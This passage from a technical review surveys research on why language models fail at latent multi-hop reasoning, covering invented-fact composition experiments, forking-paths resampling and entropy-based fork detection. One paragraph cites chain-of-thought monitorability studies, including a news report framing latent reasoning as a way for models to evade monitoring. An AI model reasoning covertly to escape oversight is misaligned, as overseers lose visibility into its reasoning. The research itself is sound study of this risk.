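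The geometry of the model's vocabulary best predicts which of these happens. Each token has one vector for input and another for output. For each kind of question, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single shift from the subject's input vector to the final answer's output vector. The better one shift worked for all the examples of a kind, the less the intermediate answer showed up. This relationship accounted for 65% of the variation between kinds of question (r² = 0.65), and for 66% on average over the models they tested, but for only 30% with a different method of reading the vectors.

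They also tested whether the intermediate answers they could see had any effect. While the model was working out the Spanish word for the opposite of one word, they inserted a vector from a run working out the German word for the opposite of a different word. The Spanish word for the second opposite became more likely. That word was not the answer to either run's question, so the vector must have carried the opposite itself and not just a finished German answer. However, the German answer also became more likely by a similar amount, and effects were smaller for questions about products and the companies that make them.

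Averaged over all questions, the intermediate answer was clearer when the model succeeded than when it failed. Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute most of this difference to the mix of questions in each group, so it supports Li, Jiang and colleagues less than it seems to. Within single kinds of question, they found strong intermediate answers in many failures too. A missing first step therefore can't be the general cause of the gap, and the errors in which Llama2-7B answers "Maria" support the same conclusion.

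Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, classified two-hop questions by the model's behaviour. A question was a factual shortcut if the model could still answer it with the subject or one of the relations hidden. It counted as latent reasoning if it was not a shortcut, it had only one valid answer, and the model named the intermediate answer when writing out its steps. Of 4,728 questions for LLaMA-2-7B, 1,878 were shortcuts and only 328 met all the conditions for latent reasoning.

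The two groups of questions also differed in the model's internal representations. In the latent-reasoning questions, the intermediate answer ranked near the top of the vocabulary in the middle layers, at the position of the subject. For example, "Peru" ranked first at "Machu Picchu". This did not happen in the shortcut questions. At "Eiffel Tower", the prominent tokens included "Seine" and "monument" but not "France", although the model still answered that the capital is Paris. A measure based on such related words distinguished the two groups with about 90% accuracy.

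A shortcut is harmless when it gives the same answer as the two hops, as with the link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris. It produces a competing answer only when the subject is strongly linked to a different one, as Chinaglia is to Italy. Yang and colleagues assign each question to one group, so their results don't show how often a model uses both routes at once on the same question.

### Whether the contests are close

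None of these four studies measured the margin between the correct answer and the wrong one on failed two-hop questions. Li, Jiang and colleagues recorded which of the two scored higher, but not by how much. Yu and colleagues measured logit differences, such as the one between Maria and Leopold, but only on single-hop questions that the model got right. The other two studies reported ranks and probabilities of intermediate answers.

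The split of 52.3% to 42.4% in Llama2-7B is a count across different questions, so it does not show whether the two answers were nearly tied on any one question. A model that was certain of Leopold on half of the questions and certain of Maria on most of the others would produce the same figures. A test for near-ties would compare the logits of the two names on each of the 568 questions and check whether the margins are smaller when the model fails than when it succeeds.

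Until someone does this, the evidence leans towards one route winning clearly. The errors go overwhelmingly to one particular candidate. The timing account gives a reason for this, and it implies that a stronger flow from the first relation should widen the lead. The main evidence for close contests is that rewording a question often changes which answer scores higher. Some questions may have a clear winner and others a close contest. Coexistence is common but not universal. In failures, the intermediate answer is often clearly present, but the correct final answer may be weak, or missing altogether when the model [can't recall the second fact after finding the first].

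### What newer models can do without written steps

The models in these experiments are small and several years behind the best. Greenblatt tested much stronger ones in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year found by adding the atomic number of technetium to 1900. To limit shortcuts, the questions join facts that rarely occur together, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

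| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are less certain than the other models' because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt prompted it to answer immediately and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

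These scores don't directly measure a compositionality gap, since a model may also fail because it doesn't know one of the facts well. Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt used better-known facts. But working in sequence clearly adds difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% when it had to add two separately recalled numbers, and 36.0% when it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum.

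Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were scored with filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but each layer still reads only from lower layers, even at earlier positions. Filler therefore can't send a result from layer 28 back to layer 6, as back attention does. Since filler helps as much as it does, a late intermediate answer is unlikely to be the only obstacle in these models.

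More recent tests use mathematics instead of joined facts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. At OpenAI, Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also help. Neither result includes a score for two-hop questions or shows which candidates were present when the models failed.

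## Facts learned separately: when the correct answer is not among the candidates

An alternative to the competition explanation is that the model never computed the correct answer. Two-hop questions about real people are a poor test of how often this happens, because the combined answer may have appeared in the model's training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) ruled out that possibility by using invented facts.

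### Invented couples and their birthplaces

The researchers made up 693 sets of a person, a spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on both facts from every set, each in 30 wordings, but never put the two facts in the same document. For 450 sets, the training data also included the two-step question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers kept the two-step questions from the other 243 sets for testing.

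All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers allowed only cities from the test set as answers, so these models could not stop at "Hay" the way Llama2-7B stopped at Mozart's mother.

A wrong city shows only that another city scored higher. The correct one could have been a close second every time. The loss, which is −ln p for the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer, can detect this. Suppose there are 200 possible cities:

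| Probability of the correct city | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, the same as any other | Chance | 5.3 |
| 2%, behind a wrong city at 40% | 0% | 3.9 |
| 30%, always in second place | 0% | 1.2 |

Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on the correct cities with the loss on cities shuffled in from other questions. The two were nearly identical throughout training in Llama and Qwen, so on average the models favoured the correct city no more than an unrelated one.

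This also makes suppression unlikely. If some components had built up support for "Showing" and others had pushed it down, the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly for the city to score about the same as the unrelated cities. However, the loss depends only on the final scores, so it can't rule out a faint trace of the correct city in the middle layers.

### When the models could join facts

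The same models could combine facts under easier conditions. Llama 3 8B scored above chance when both facts of a set always appeared together in one training document. It also scored above chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts along with those of ten other sets.

Training on both facts together may let the model link Russ directly to Showing without using Hay. To make this harder, the researchers put facts about other couples between the two. Accuracy fell with three other couples and reached chance with ten, but even then the loss stayed lower than for shuffled answers. The model had therefore retained some information that accuracy didn't capture, though not necessarily the answer. A model that had learned only which eleven cities appeared in the same document as Russ would have a loss of about 2.4, well below the 5.3 for a guess among 200.

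The clearest success came when a model had to combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact over 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts without writing out the steps. No shortcut could link a newly invented person to Scala's creator, so the model must have gone through both steps.

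### Two remedies that failed

An intermediate answer is of little use if it arrives too late, so Balesni and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B store the first facts in earlier layers than the second. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and finally all layers on questions that combined the two. The loss on new questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. They had reason to doubt that order was the whole problem. If facts were stored at random depths, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%.

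The other remedy rewarded the model during training for representing the spouse at layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes the spouse. One version of the reward used the logit lens to check whether the vector there favoured the spouse's name, and a second compared the vector with the name's input vector. Neither version raised accuracy on new questions.

This second failure doesn't show what the model would have done if it had represented the spouse's name. The model learned to do so on the training questions but not on the new ones, where the logit-lens loss was about 10, equivalent to a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000 for the correct name.

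### Why the second step is missing

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model learns "Hay" as something to output after "Russ", and that "Hay" in this form may not work as the starting point for another lookup. They concede that this does not explain why the model can combine an invented fact with a real one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied the problem in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The training data also contained 273,600 joined questions, but these drew on only 95% of the facts. The model met the other 5% only on their own. Its accuracy on new joined questions depended mainly on the second fact:

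| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Used in joined examples | Used in joined examples | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Used in joined examples | Over 80% |
| Used in joined examples | Seen only alone | Near 0% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near 0% |

Researchers using the logit lens found that the intermediate answer is present by layer 5, which leaves layers 6 to 8 to look up the second fact. But when the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers look up the fact and the upper layers only convert the result into an output. A fact that the model has seen only on its own is therefore missing from the upper layers, where the second lookup takes place.

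Attention-blocking experiments support this account. Preventing layers 6 to 8 from attending to the subject of a single fact hardly changed accuracy, but preventing them from attending to the position that holds the intermediate answer in a joined question reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

They also repaired the model by training its upper layers further on the missing facts, supplied as internal vectors. Accuracy on the two failing groups rose substantially, although no joined question had used those facts. This training would have added little if other components had merely been suppressing the second step. Another repair made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so both halves could look up the same facts. Accuracy on the failing groups then reached 97% and 84%.

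Sharing weights isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) had far fewer joined examples per fact, and their shared-weight model answered at most 1.2% of questions whose intermediate entity had never played that role in training. They then designed a model that runs the same layers a second time, with the intermediate answer passed in as if it were an ordinary input word. Under normal training, its accuracy on these questions peaked at 78% on average, then declined even though the model could still recall both facts. A correct candidate can therefore disappear during training without the model forgetting the facts behind it.

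The dependence on training examples also holds for facts in ordinary English. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people and tried nine ways of adding joined facts to the training text. Their GPT-2 model correctly answered up to 76% of two-hop questions about people who appeared in such text, and 1% to 2% of those about everyone else.

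Changing the training data can enable a model to combine separately learned facts without changing its architecture. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained a small transformer on each fact twice, the second time with a placeholder that shifted the fact to the position a second fact occupies in a joined question. The model then answered joined questions about facts it had never seen combined. This worked only if the facts in the joined examples also appeared in the shifted form.

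These results suggest why Llama could connect a fictional person to the creator of Scala but could not connect Russ to Showing. Ordinary text probably gave the model plenty of practice using Scala as an intermediate step, whereas Hay had never been one. This is an inference from small models, since no one can inspect Llama's training text for such cases.

Even with a real second fact, 20% is well below the 65% that the model's knowledge would allow. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) traced much of the remaining failure to the first step. Shi taught models new facts about real subjects, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models often named the old country's head of state, or just said "Japan".

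Shi then replaced the vector at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [that person]" with the vector the original model forms when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on how Shi had taught the fact. Accuracy was at most 20% when Shi inserted the vector for the old country or an unrelated entity. So the model could still do the second step, but that step had not received the right input.

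Training Llama-3-8B with a method that directly produces the right input raised its score on joined questions of the Scala type from 17% to 49%. The model scored 67% when the question named the real entity. Shi's tests all use a second fact known from pretraining, so they don't show whether the same method would help with Russ and Showing.

### Weak recall

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about real facts with up to four hops. Among four-hop questions for which the model could answer each step separately, Llama 3-8B failed 59% and the older GPT-J-6B failed 81%.

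They read the models' internal vectors with Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a separate prompt and has the model describe it in words. If a model worked through the hops in order, the first intermediate answer should become readable at an earlier layer than the final answer. In Llama 3-8B, the final answer became readable first in 37% of the two-hop questions and 70% of the four-hop questions that they could compare. They call this layer-order inversion.

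The proposed explanation is a process of recall and extraction. Perceptrons in the early layers recall many related facts at once, including some that belong to later hops, at several positions in the text. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts an answer from these facts. On this account, an answer can gain support before every earlier step is complete.

The evidence for inversion is stronger in Llama 3-8B than in GPT-J-6B. On four-hop questions in Llama 3-8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average and the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6, but one of the filters for random output reduced this difference to 0.2 layers. In GPT-J-6B, the intermediate answer became readable about four layers before the final answer.

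When the final answer was wrong, both models' vectors yielded the entities of later hops less often, even though the models could answer every step separately. Liu and colleagues distinguish two failures. In one, the early layers recall too little about the later hops. In the other, the deeper layers don't amplify the final answer enough, so it stays weak or is only as strong as the intermediate answers.

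This comparison is across different questions, so the questions themselves could explain part of the gap. Famous entities are probably easier both to read from a vector and to give as an answer. A fairer test would compare successes and failures on the same question in different wordings.

The model may also recall the correct answer weakly, which falls between absence and a close contest. In the table of invented probabilities, the correct city at 2% is four times as likely as an average city, so the model has some information about it. But its logit is 3 below that of the top answer, a gap that could arise without any component suppressing the correct city. Weak recall leads to a close contest only if the leading wrong answer is weak too. The case in which the final answer matches the intermediate ones may be an example of weak recall.

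### Telling a missing candidate from a suppressed one

The three cases differ in what the model has worked out:

- An absent candidate gets no more support than an unrelated answer of the same type.
- A weakly recalled candidate gets more support than unrelated answers, but too little to win.
- A suppressed candidate has enough support to win, but identifiable components cancel or outweigh it.

Telling them apart takes more than one test, and each needs unrelated answers of the same type for comparison, such as the cities of other people:

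| Test | Absent | Weakly recalled | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare final scores | Level with unrelated answers | Somewhat higher | Can be higher, level or lower |
| Read the middle layers | Level throughout | Somewhat higher | Clearly higher at some layer |
| Remove support for the wrong answer | All other answers gain alike | Correct answer gains but seldom wins | Correct answer often wins |
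| Supply the intermediate answer | Correct answer appears if only the first step had failed | Correct answer gains | Little change if the model already had it |

The comparison matters most for the removal test, because probabilities must add up to 100%. If a knockout eliminates a wrong city that had 90%, every other city becomes ten times as likely. A correct city that rises from 0.5% to 5% has therefore gained nothing relative to unrelated cities. In the coin-flip problems, however, most of the probability that the wrong name lost went to the correct name, which would not happen if the correct name were not a candidate.

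Patching in the intermediate answer can create a correct candidate that the model did not have before. A successful patch therefore shows which step was missing, but not that the correct answer was already among the candidates. If the patch fails, the second step may be missing, as in the small transformers that had the intermediate answer by layer 5 but still could not continue.

Balesni and colleagues made the first comparison but did not remove components or insert the spouse's vector. Doing both on the 243 test questions would show whether their models failed to retrieve the spouse, failed at the second lookup, or both. It would also show whether other components had cancelled a correct city before the output.

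## Words in a written solution at which the outcome changes

The experiments so far examined a model's internals to explain why it chose one token or gave one answer. A written solution contains hundreds of such choices, and each word becomes part of the input for the words after it. Resampling compares written trajectories to show which words affect the final answer, and it needs no access to the model's internal vectors.

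### Following the answer through one solution

In December 2024, Bigelow and colleagues introduced a thorough version of this method, forking-paths analysis:

1. Let the model write one solution by greedy decoding.
2. At every token of that solution, list the tokens that had a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them.
3. Put each listed token in that place and let the model finish the solution 30 times.
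4. Collect the final answers and average them, giving each listed token a weight equal to its probability.

For the share of correct answers, the last step amounts to

share before the word = Σ (probability of word w) × (share after word w)

Suppose a pair of concert tickets costs $40 and the question asks what five people would pay. The model has written "Each" and can continue in two ways (the numbers are invented):

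| Next word | Probability | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "pair" | 75% | 100% |
| "ticket" | 25% | 20% |

The model writes "ticket" here 25% of the time, and then only 20% of its answers are correct, because few continuations fix the slip. When it writes something else, all of its answers are correct. The share of correct answers before this word is therefore 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 20%, or 80%. Bigelow and colleagues call such a word a forking token.

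Because of the averaging, "ticket" can have a probability of at most 25%, even if "pair" always leads to the right answer. If it were more likely, the share beforehand would be below 80%. So with two candidates, a fall from 80% to 20% at one word can happen only when the model samples the less likely word. A greedy solution takes the most likely word, which has at least half the probability when there are two candidates, so its share could fall from 80% to 60% at most. A steeper fall in a greedy solution requires at least three candidates, with the most likely one having less than half the probability.

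Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks and about a million tokens per question. A statistical test for sudden shifts found at least one in 63% of last-letter problems, 43% of exam questions, 32% of questions that require combining several facts and just under a third of mathematics problems. It found shifts in only 7% of the stories and none of the coin-flip problems.

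One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model named an actress in its first step. It wrote "Mia Sara", who was born on June 19, 1967, and almost every continuation after that ended with her. When the researchers tried "Robin", one of the other tokens available at that point, the model gave quite different answers.

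In a physics question, the model set up an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer, but then wrote 9.8, the familiar acceleration due to gravity on Earth, which may be why the model wrote it. The digit 9 had a probability of 54% and the digit 8 had 29%, so the correct digit was 0.6 logits behind. At other forks, the competing words had no obvious connection to the content. In one mathematics problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

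Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of finishing a solution without drawing any token that would shift the answers sharply. With two possible answers, their threshold for a sharp shift is about 42 percentage points. The average chance was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. These low figures suggest that solutions are extremely unstable, but that is hard to reconcile with the coin-flip problems, where the chance was only 20% even though the test detected no sudden shifts.

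Noise could explain some of the discrepancy. The published formula weights each continuation by its probability, although the sampling already favours probable continuations, so a few of the 30 could dominate the estimate.

### Separating jumps from noise

Even with equal weights, 30 continuations give only a rough estimate of the share of correct answers. If the true share is 50%, the estimate will typically be off by 9 percentage points, so the share will seem to change at almost every word. With 1,000 continuations, the typical error is 1.6 points.

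Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (*Forking Fast*, 2026) used larger samples to find out how much of the movement is real. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 multiple-choice questions. They drew 200 continuations for each alternative, at every token for Llama and at every sentence for the reasoning model. On two questions they drew 1,000.

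Most of the movement disappeared as the sample size grew, and the difference between independent batches shrank almost exactly with the square root of the sample size, as it would if chance were the only cause. The distribution of answers then stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, separated by a few sharp jumps, some at a single token.

Their lower-compute method uses this shape. It first divides the solution into stretches at the points where the answers seem to jump. Within each stretch, it pools the counts from neighbouring positions, weighting the nearest most heavily. It never pools across a jump, because that would blur the jump. It chooses the jump detector's sensitivity and the width of the pooling by holding back part of the data and checking which settings predict that part best.

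For Llama, smoothing made five continuations per alternative about as accurate as 110 without smoothing. With 100 continuations, smoothing was equivalent to having only 1.6 times as many. Most of the savings come from stretches where the outcome changes little. Smoothing still helped near jumps of at least 10 percentage points, but it gave no benefit when the minimum was 15 points and did slightly worse than the raw counts when it was 20. Testing every sixteenth token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near jumps. Finding the exact word at which an answer changes therefore still takes a lot of computation.

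A sudden improvement can also be an artefact of the length limit on continuations. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut solutions by two small models at various points and allowed 1,024 tokens for each continuation. One model, Ministral-3 3B, seemed to have breakthroughs, points after which it usually solved the problem. But it could solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens of its solution when the limit was 4,096 tokens, so the apparent breakthroughs were the points at which the remaining work fitted within 1,024 tokens.

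Bulut therefore compared continuations with fresh attempts that used the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model had a stretch of written reasoning that gave a large advantage and that a fresh 4,096-token attempt couldn't replace. *Forking Fast* capped continuations at 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model, so the length limit could have caused some of its late jumps. A length limit explains sudden gains better than sudden losses, such as the one at "Mia Sara".

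### Uncertain words that change nothing

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so many researchers look for forks where the entropy is high. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines the 0.5% of tokens with the highest entropy in two collections of mathematics solutions and reports that they typically mark points that guide the reasoning. Its evidence is a word cloud of these tokens, which can't show whether a different token would have changed the answer.

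Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, point out that a model may hesitate between "company" and "company's" when both lead to the same answer. In these invented cases, the share of correct answers before the word is always 80%:

| Choice | Probabilities | Correct answers after each | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "company" or "company's" | 50% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 0.69 |
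| "pair" or "ticket" | 75% / 25% | 100% / 20% | 0.56 |
| "plus" or "minus" | 97% / 3% | 82% / 20% | 0.13 |

The choice with the highest entropy is the only one that doesn't change the outcome. A position is a fork when its candidate tokens lead to different outcomes, and entropy doesn't measure this.

Pang and colleagues studied models that decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact. They start from the positions with the highest entropy, replace each token with its most likely alternatives, and let the model continue several times from each alternative. A position counts as a fork if enough continuations after any one alternative end with a different answer from the original solution. Most synonyms should not change the answer often enough to meet this criterion.

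The procedure has two gaps. It never tests low-entropy positions, so it would miss "plus" or "minus". It also compares the new answers with one original answer. If the original solution was among the 20% that went wrong, 80% of the continuations after "company's" would reach a different answer, and the procedure could count a harmless synonym as a fork. Forking-paths analysis avoids the second problem by also resampling after the original token.

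Forking-paths analysis ignores tokens with a probability below 5%. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote a wrong name in the coin-flip problems, its average entropy matched a split of about 98% to 2%, so the method would not test the correct name at a typical error of this kind.

Two other studies show that a token's entropy, or its effect on later wording, can be a poor guide to its effect on correctness. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) knocked out tokens to identify those a model needs for correct reasoning. The size of the effect had almost no correlation with entropy (an absolute correlation below 0.07 on a standard set of mathematics problems). *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) varied the first meaningful word of a solution, which changed the text that followed but made little difference to whether the answer was correct.

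Uncertainty can still help decide where to branch. In *Fork-Think with Confidence*, Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) started 32 continuations from the token in the first 2,048 where the model was least confident, instead of from the beginning, and took a majority vote. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 81.8%, compared with 80.1% for the usual method, and used 30% fewer tokens. On graduate-level science questions, however, a DeepSeek model of the same size scored 62.1% with branching and 66.9% with the usual method. Branching at an uncertain word avoids regenerating the text before it, even if the word isn't a fork.

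### Where failed solutions first go wrong

A solution can go off course without containing a false statement. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, tested early OpenAI models on small logic puzzles. In one example, the model has to show that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. After it works out that Fae is a carnivore, the next useful step is that carnivores are not herbivorous. If it instead writes that carnivores are mammals, so Fae is a mammal, the step is valid but leads away from the goal.

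In incorrect proofs by InstructGPT, the best model, valid but misleading steps were by far the most common first departure from the correct proof. The model sometimes returned to the correct proof, but became less likely to do so the longer it stayed away. Saparov and He used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the misleading steps. If there was competition at these points, it was between two true steps, only one of which was useful.

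Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for first errors in much longer solutions. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, problems from AIME and the easier AMC competition. They split each solution at its blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge every segment, with human checks. They defined the start of a failure as the point where an invalid segment follows a valid one.

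Over 85% of these failures began in the first 30% of the solution. Only one segment was invalid in 43.5% of the solutions with errors. The text after the error usually remained coherent and consistent with the mistaken premise, much like the propagation errors Dziri and colleagues found in multiplication. Incorrect solutions also had many more segments than correct ones.

This extra length makes the errors seem to come earlier than they do. A mistake in the 12th segment is halfway through the solution if the model stops after 24 segments, but only 20% of the way through if it goes on to write 60. Counting segments from the beginning, and comparing with correct solutions to similar problems, would show whether the early steps are actually riskier.

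Zhu and colleagues found that entropy spiked in the segments where failures began and was higher on average in invalid segments than in valid ones. Li and colleagues found the same kind of warning sign at wrong tokens. But Zhu and colleagues averaged entropy over whole segments, so the spike doesn't show which word was responsible or whether the correct word was a close second.

The researchers then returned to the last valid segment before each failure and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20% of the failed solutions, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. They conclude that these errors come from the path the model happened to take rather than from a lack of knowledge.

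That conclusion is reasonable for the solutions that recovered, but the criterion is lenient. If each attempt has a 2% chance of continuing correctly, ten attempts will produce at least one success 18% of the time. A comparison with fresh attempts, like Bulut's, would show whether the valid beginning helped. For most failures, no sampled continuation succeeded, even though the preceding steps were judged valid. In those cases the correct path may have been very unlikely or beyond the model's ability, and neither looks like close competition between trajectories.

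Zhu and colleagues also built a correction method, GUARD, which acts when entropy is unusually high at the start of a new segment. It generates three continuations of 200 tokens: the model's greedy choice, one that begins with "Wait," and one with "Let me reconsider:". It keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy. Late in a solution, it also stops the model from starting another round of reasoning by replacing "Wait" with the marker that ends the reasoning.

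On eight benchmarks, GUARD raised the average accuracy of the model's 7-billion-parameter version from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without the late stopping rule, accuracy was 53.0%, so branching at uncertain points added only 1.7 points by itself. Branching and the stopping rule depend on each other, though, because removing any one of the three branches lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points. All solutions had a limit of 10,000 tokens, so much of the improvement may come from finishing within that limit.

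### Replacing a few tokens with those of a stronger model

Another way to find important words is to compare two models on the same text. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, let Qwen3-0.6B-Base write solutions and checked at every token what the much stronger Qwen3-8B would have predicted. They measured disagreement by cross-entropy:

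disagreement = −Σ p_weak(v) ln p_strong(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the weak model is certain of a token, the disagreement is 4.6 when the strong model gives that token a probability of 1%, and 0.01 when it gives 99%.

A small share of tokens accounted for most of the disagreement between the two models. They were concentrated near the beginning of the solution, peaking about 5% of the way through, and often involved planning, such as deciding to check a step. They also overlapped strongly with the tokens at which the weak model had high entropy. Part of this overlap comes from measuring disagreement by cross-entropy, which equals the weak model's entropy plus a term for how far the two models differ.

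Shen and colleagues then let the strong model write single tokens. When the disagreement was both high overall and well above its recent average, the strong model supplied the next token, and the weak model immediately took over again. These are the averages over six mathematics benchmarks, where the last column gives the share of problems that the system solved at least once in eight attempts:

| System | Tokens from the strong model | Accuracy | Solved in eight attempts |
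|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Opening tokens only | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| High disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| High disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Reasoning version of the weak model | 0% | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Strong model alone | 100% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Replacing 4% of the tokens closed 91% of the gap between the weak model and its own reasoning version in problems solved within eight attempts, and 53% of the gap in ordinary accuracy. In a 1,000-token solution, 4% is 40 replacements and 13% is 130, so "a few" is relative to the length. Still, the choice of positions clearly matters, since replacing 4% of tokens at points of high disagreement worked better than replacing 25% at random positions or at the beginning. Across 400 problems, the replacements corrected 152 wrong answers and spoiled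 only 3 right ones.

These results show that the weak model can carry out many steps correctly once the strong model makes certain choices for it. They don't show that the correct choice was already among the weak model's candidates, because the strong model determines both where to intervene and what to write. A third of the replacements were planning words, compared with 1.9% of the weak model's ordinary text. In a problem about football scores, the weak model alone misread a clause and then repeated itself endlessly. With help, it wrote words such as "But" and "Wait", reread the clause and resolved the confusion. The improvement came from this extra check, not from replacing a wrong number with a right one.

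A stricter experiment would replace a token only when the weak model had already given the strong model's token a probability of at least 5%. If most of the improvement remained, the weak model would often have had the better continuation available but generated a different one.

### Whether a fork in the text reflects a contest inside the model

A fork gives some evidence about two of the three claims in the competition hypothesis. Forking-paths analysis tries only tokens with a probability of at least 5%, so any alternative it tests has a logit less than 3 below that of the most likely token. If one of these alternatives leads mostly to correct answers, a good continuation was present in the final scores and fairly close to the top. This holds for "Robin" and for the digit 8 in the physics question.

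A fork gives no evidence about the third claim, that an identifiable component determines which continuation the model produces. Probabilities of 75% for "pair" and 25% for "ticket" could come from two groups of attention heads, each supporting one word, or from a single component that raises both scores by different amounts. A fork therefore shows that several continuations were possible, but not that separate components supported them.

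Candidates can also compete inside the model without producing a fork in the text, if the correct one ends up much less probable at the output. Some uncertain outcomes are not decided by any single word. Bulut took 148 points from which a model had solved the problem in one, two or three of four attempts, and doubled the number of attempts to eight. From 55 of these points, the model still succeeded three to five times. The outcome from such points may depend on many later choices.

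A few studies have begun to connect the text with the model's internal vectors. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that a model is easier to steer at tokens where its outcome is more uncertain. They measured the outcomes with forking-paths analysis and steered the model by adding the average difference between two groups of internal vectors.

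One would expect this correlation even if the model had no separate components for each outcome, because the same change in logits shifts the probabilities most where the scores are close.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) resampled after each reasoning step and found that the model's internal vectors contain substantial information about how likely each later behaviour is. The features that encode this information differ from those that earlier work used for steering. So a solution's likely outcome can be predicted from the model's internal vectors, but the features that predict the outcome need not be the ones that determine it.

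Head knockouts could test the connection more directly. An experimenter could use resampling to find real forks in a set of solutions, then find comparison positions with the same top-two margin where both words lead to the same answers. If forks reflect competition between lines of reasoning, knocking out particular heads should consistently shift the model towards the correct branch at many forks but have no consistent effect at the comparison positions. If the effects are similar at both kinds of position, the heads only affect the choice between closely scored words, and the fork matters because of the text that follows it.

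## Rounding errors that change the answer

Under greedy decoding, a model always writes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because the hardware rounds numbers differently from one setup to another. Rounding errors change the scores slightly, regardless of what the tokens mean, and can reverse the order of two candidates only if their scores were nearly tied. They therefore provide a natural experiment on how close the candidates were.

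### Why the same calculation gives different results

Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with 7 mantissa bits, which hold a number's significant digits. FP16 has 10 mantissa bits, and the 32-bit format FP32 has 23.

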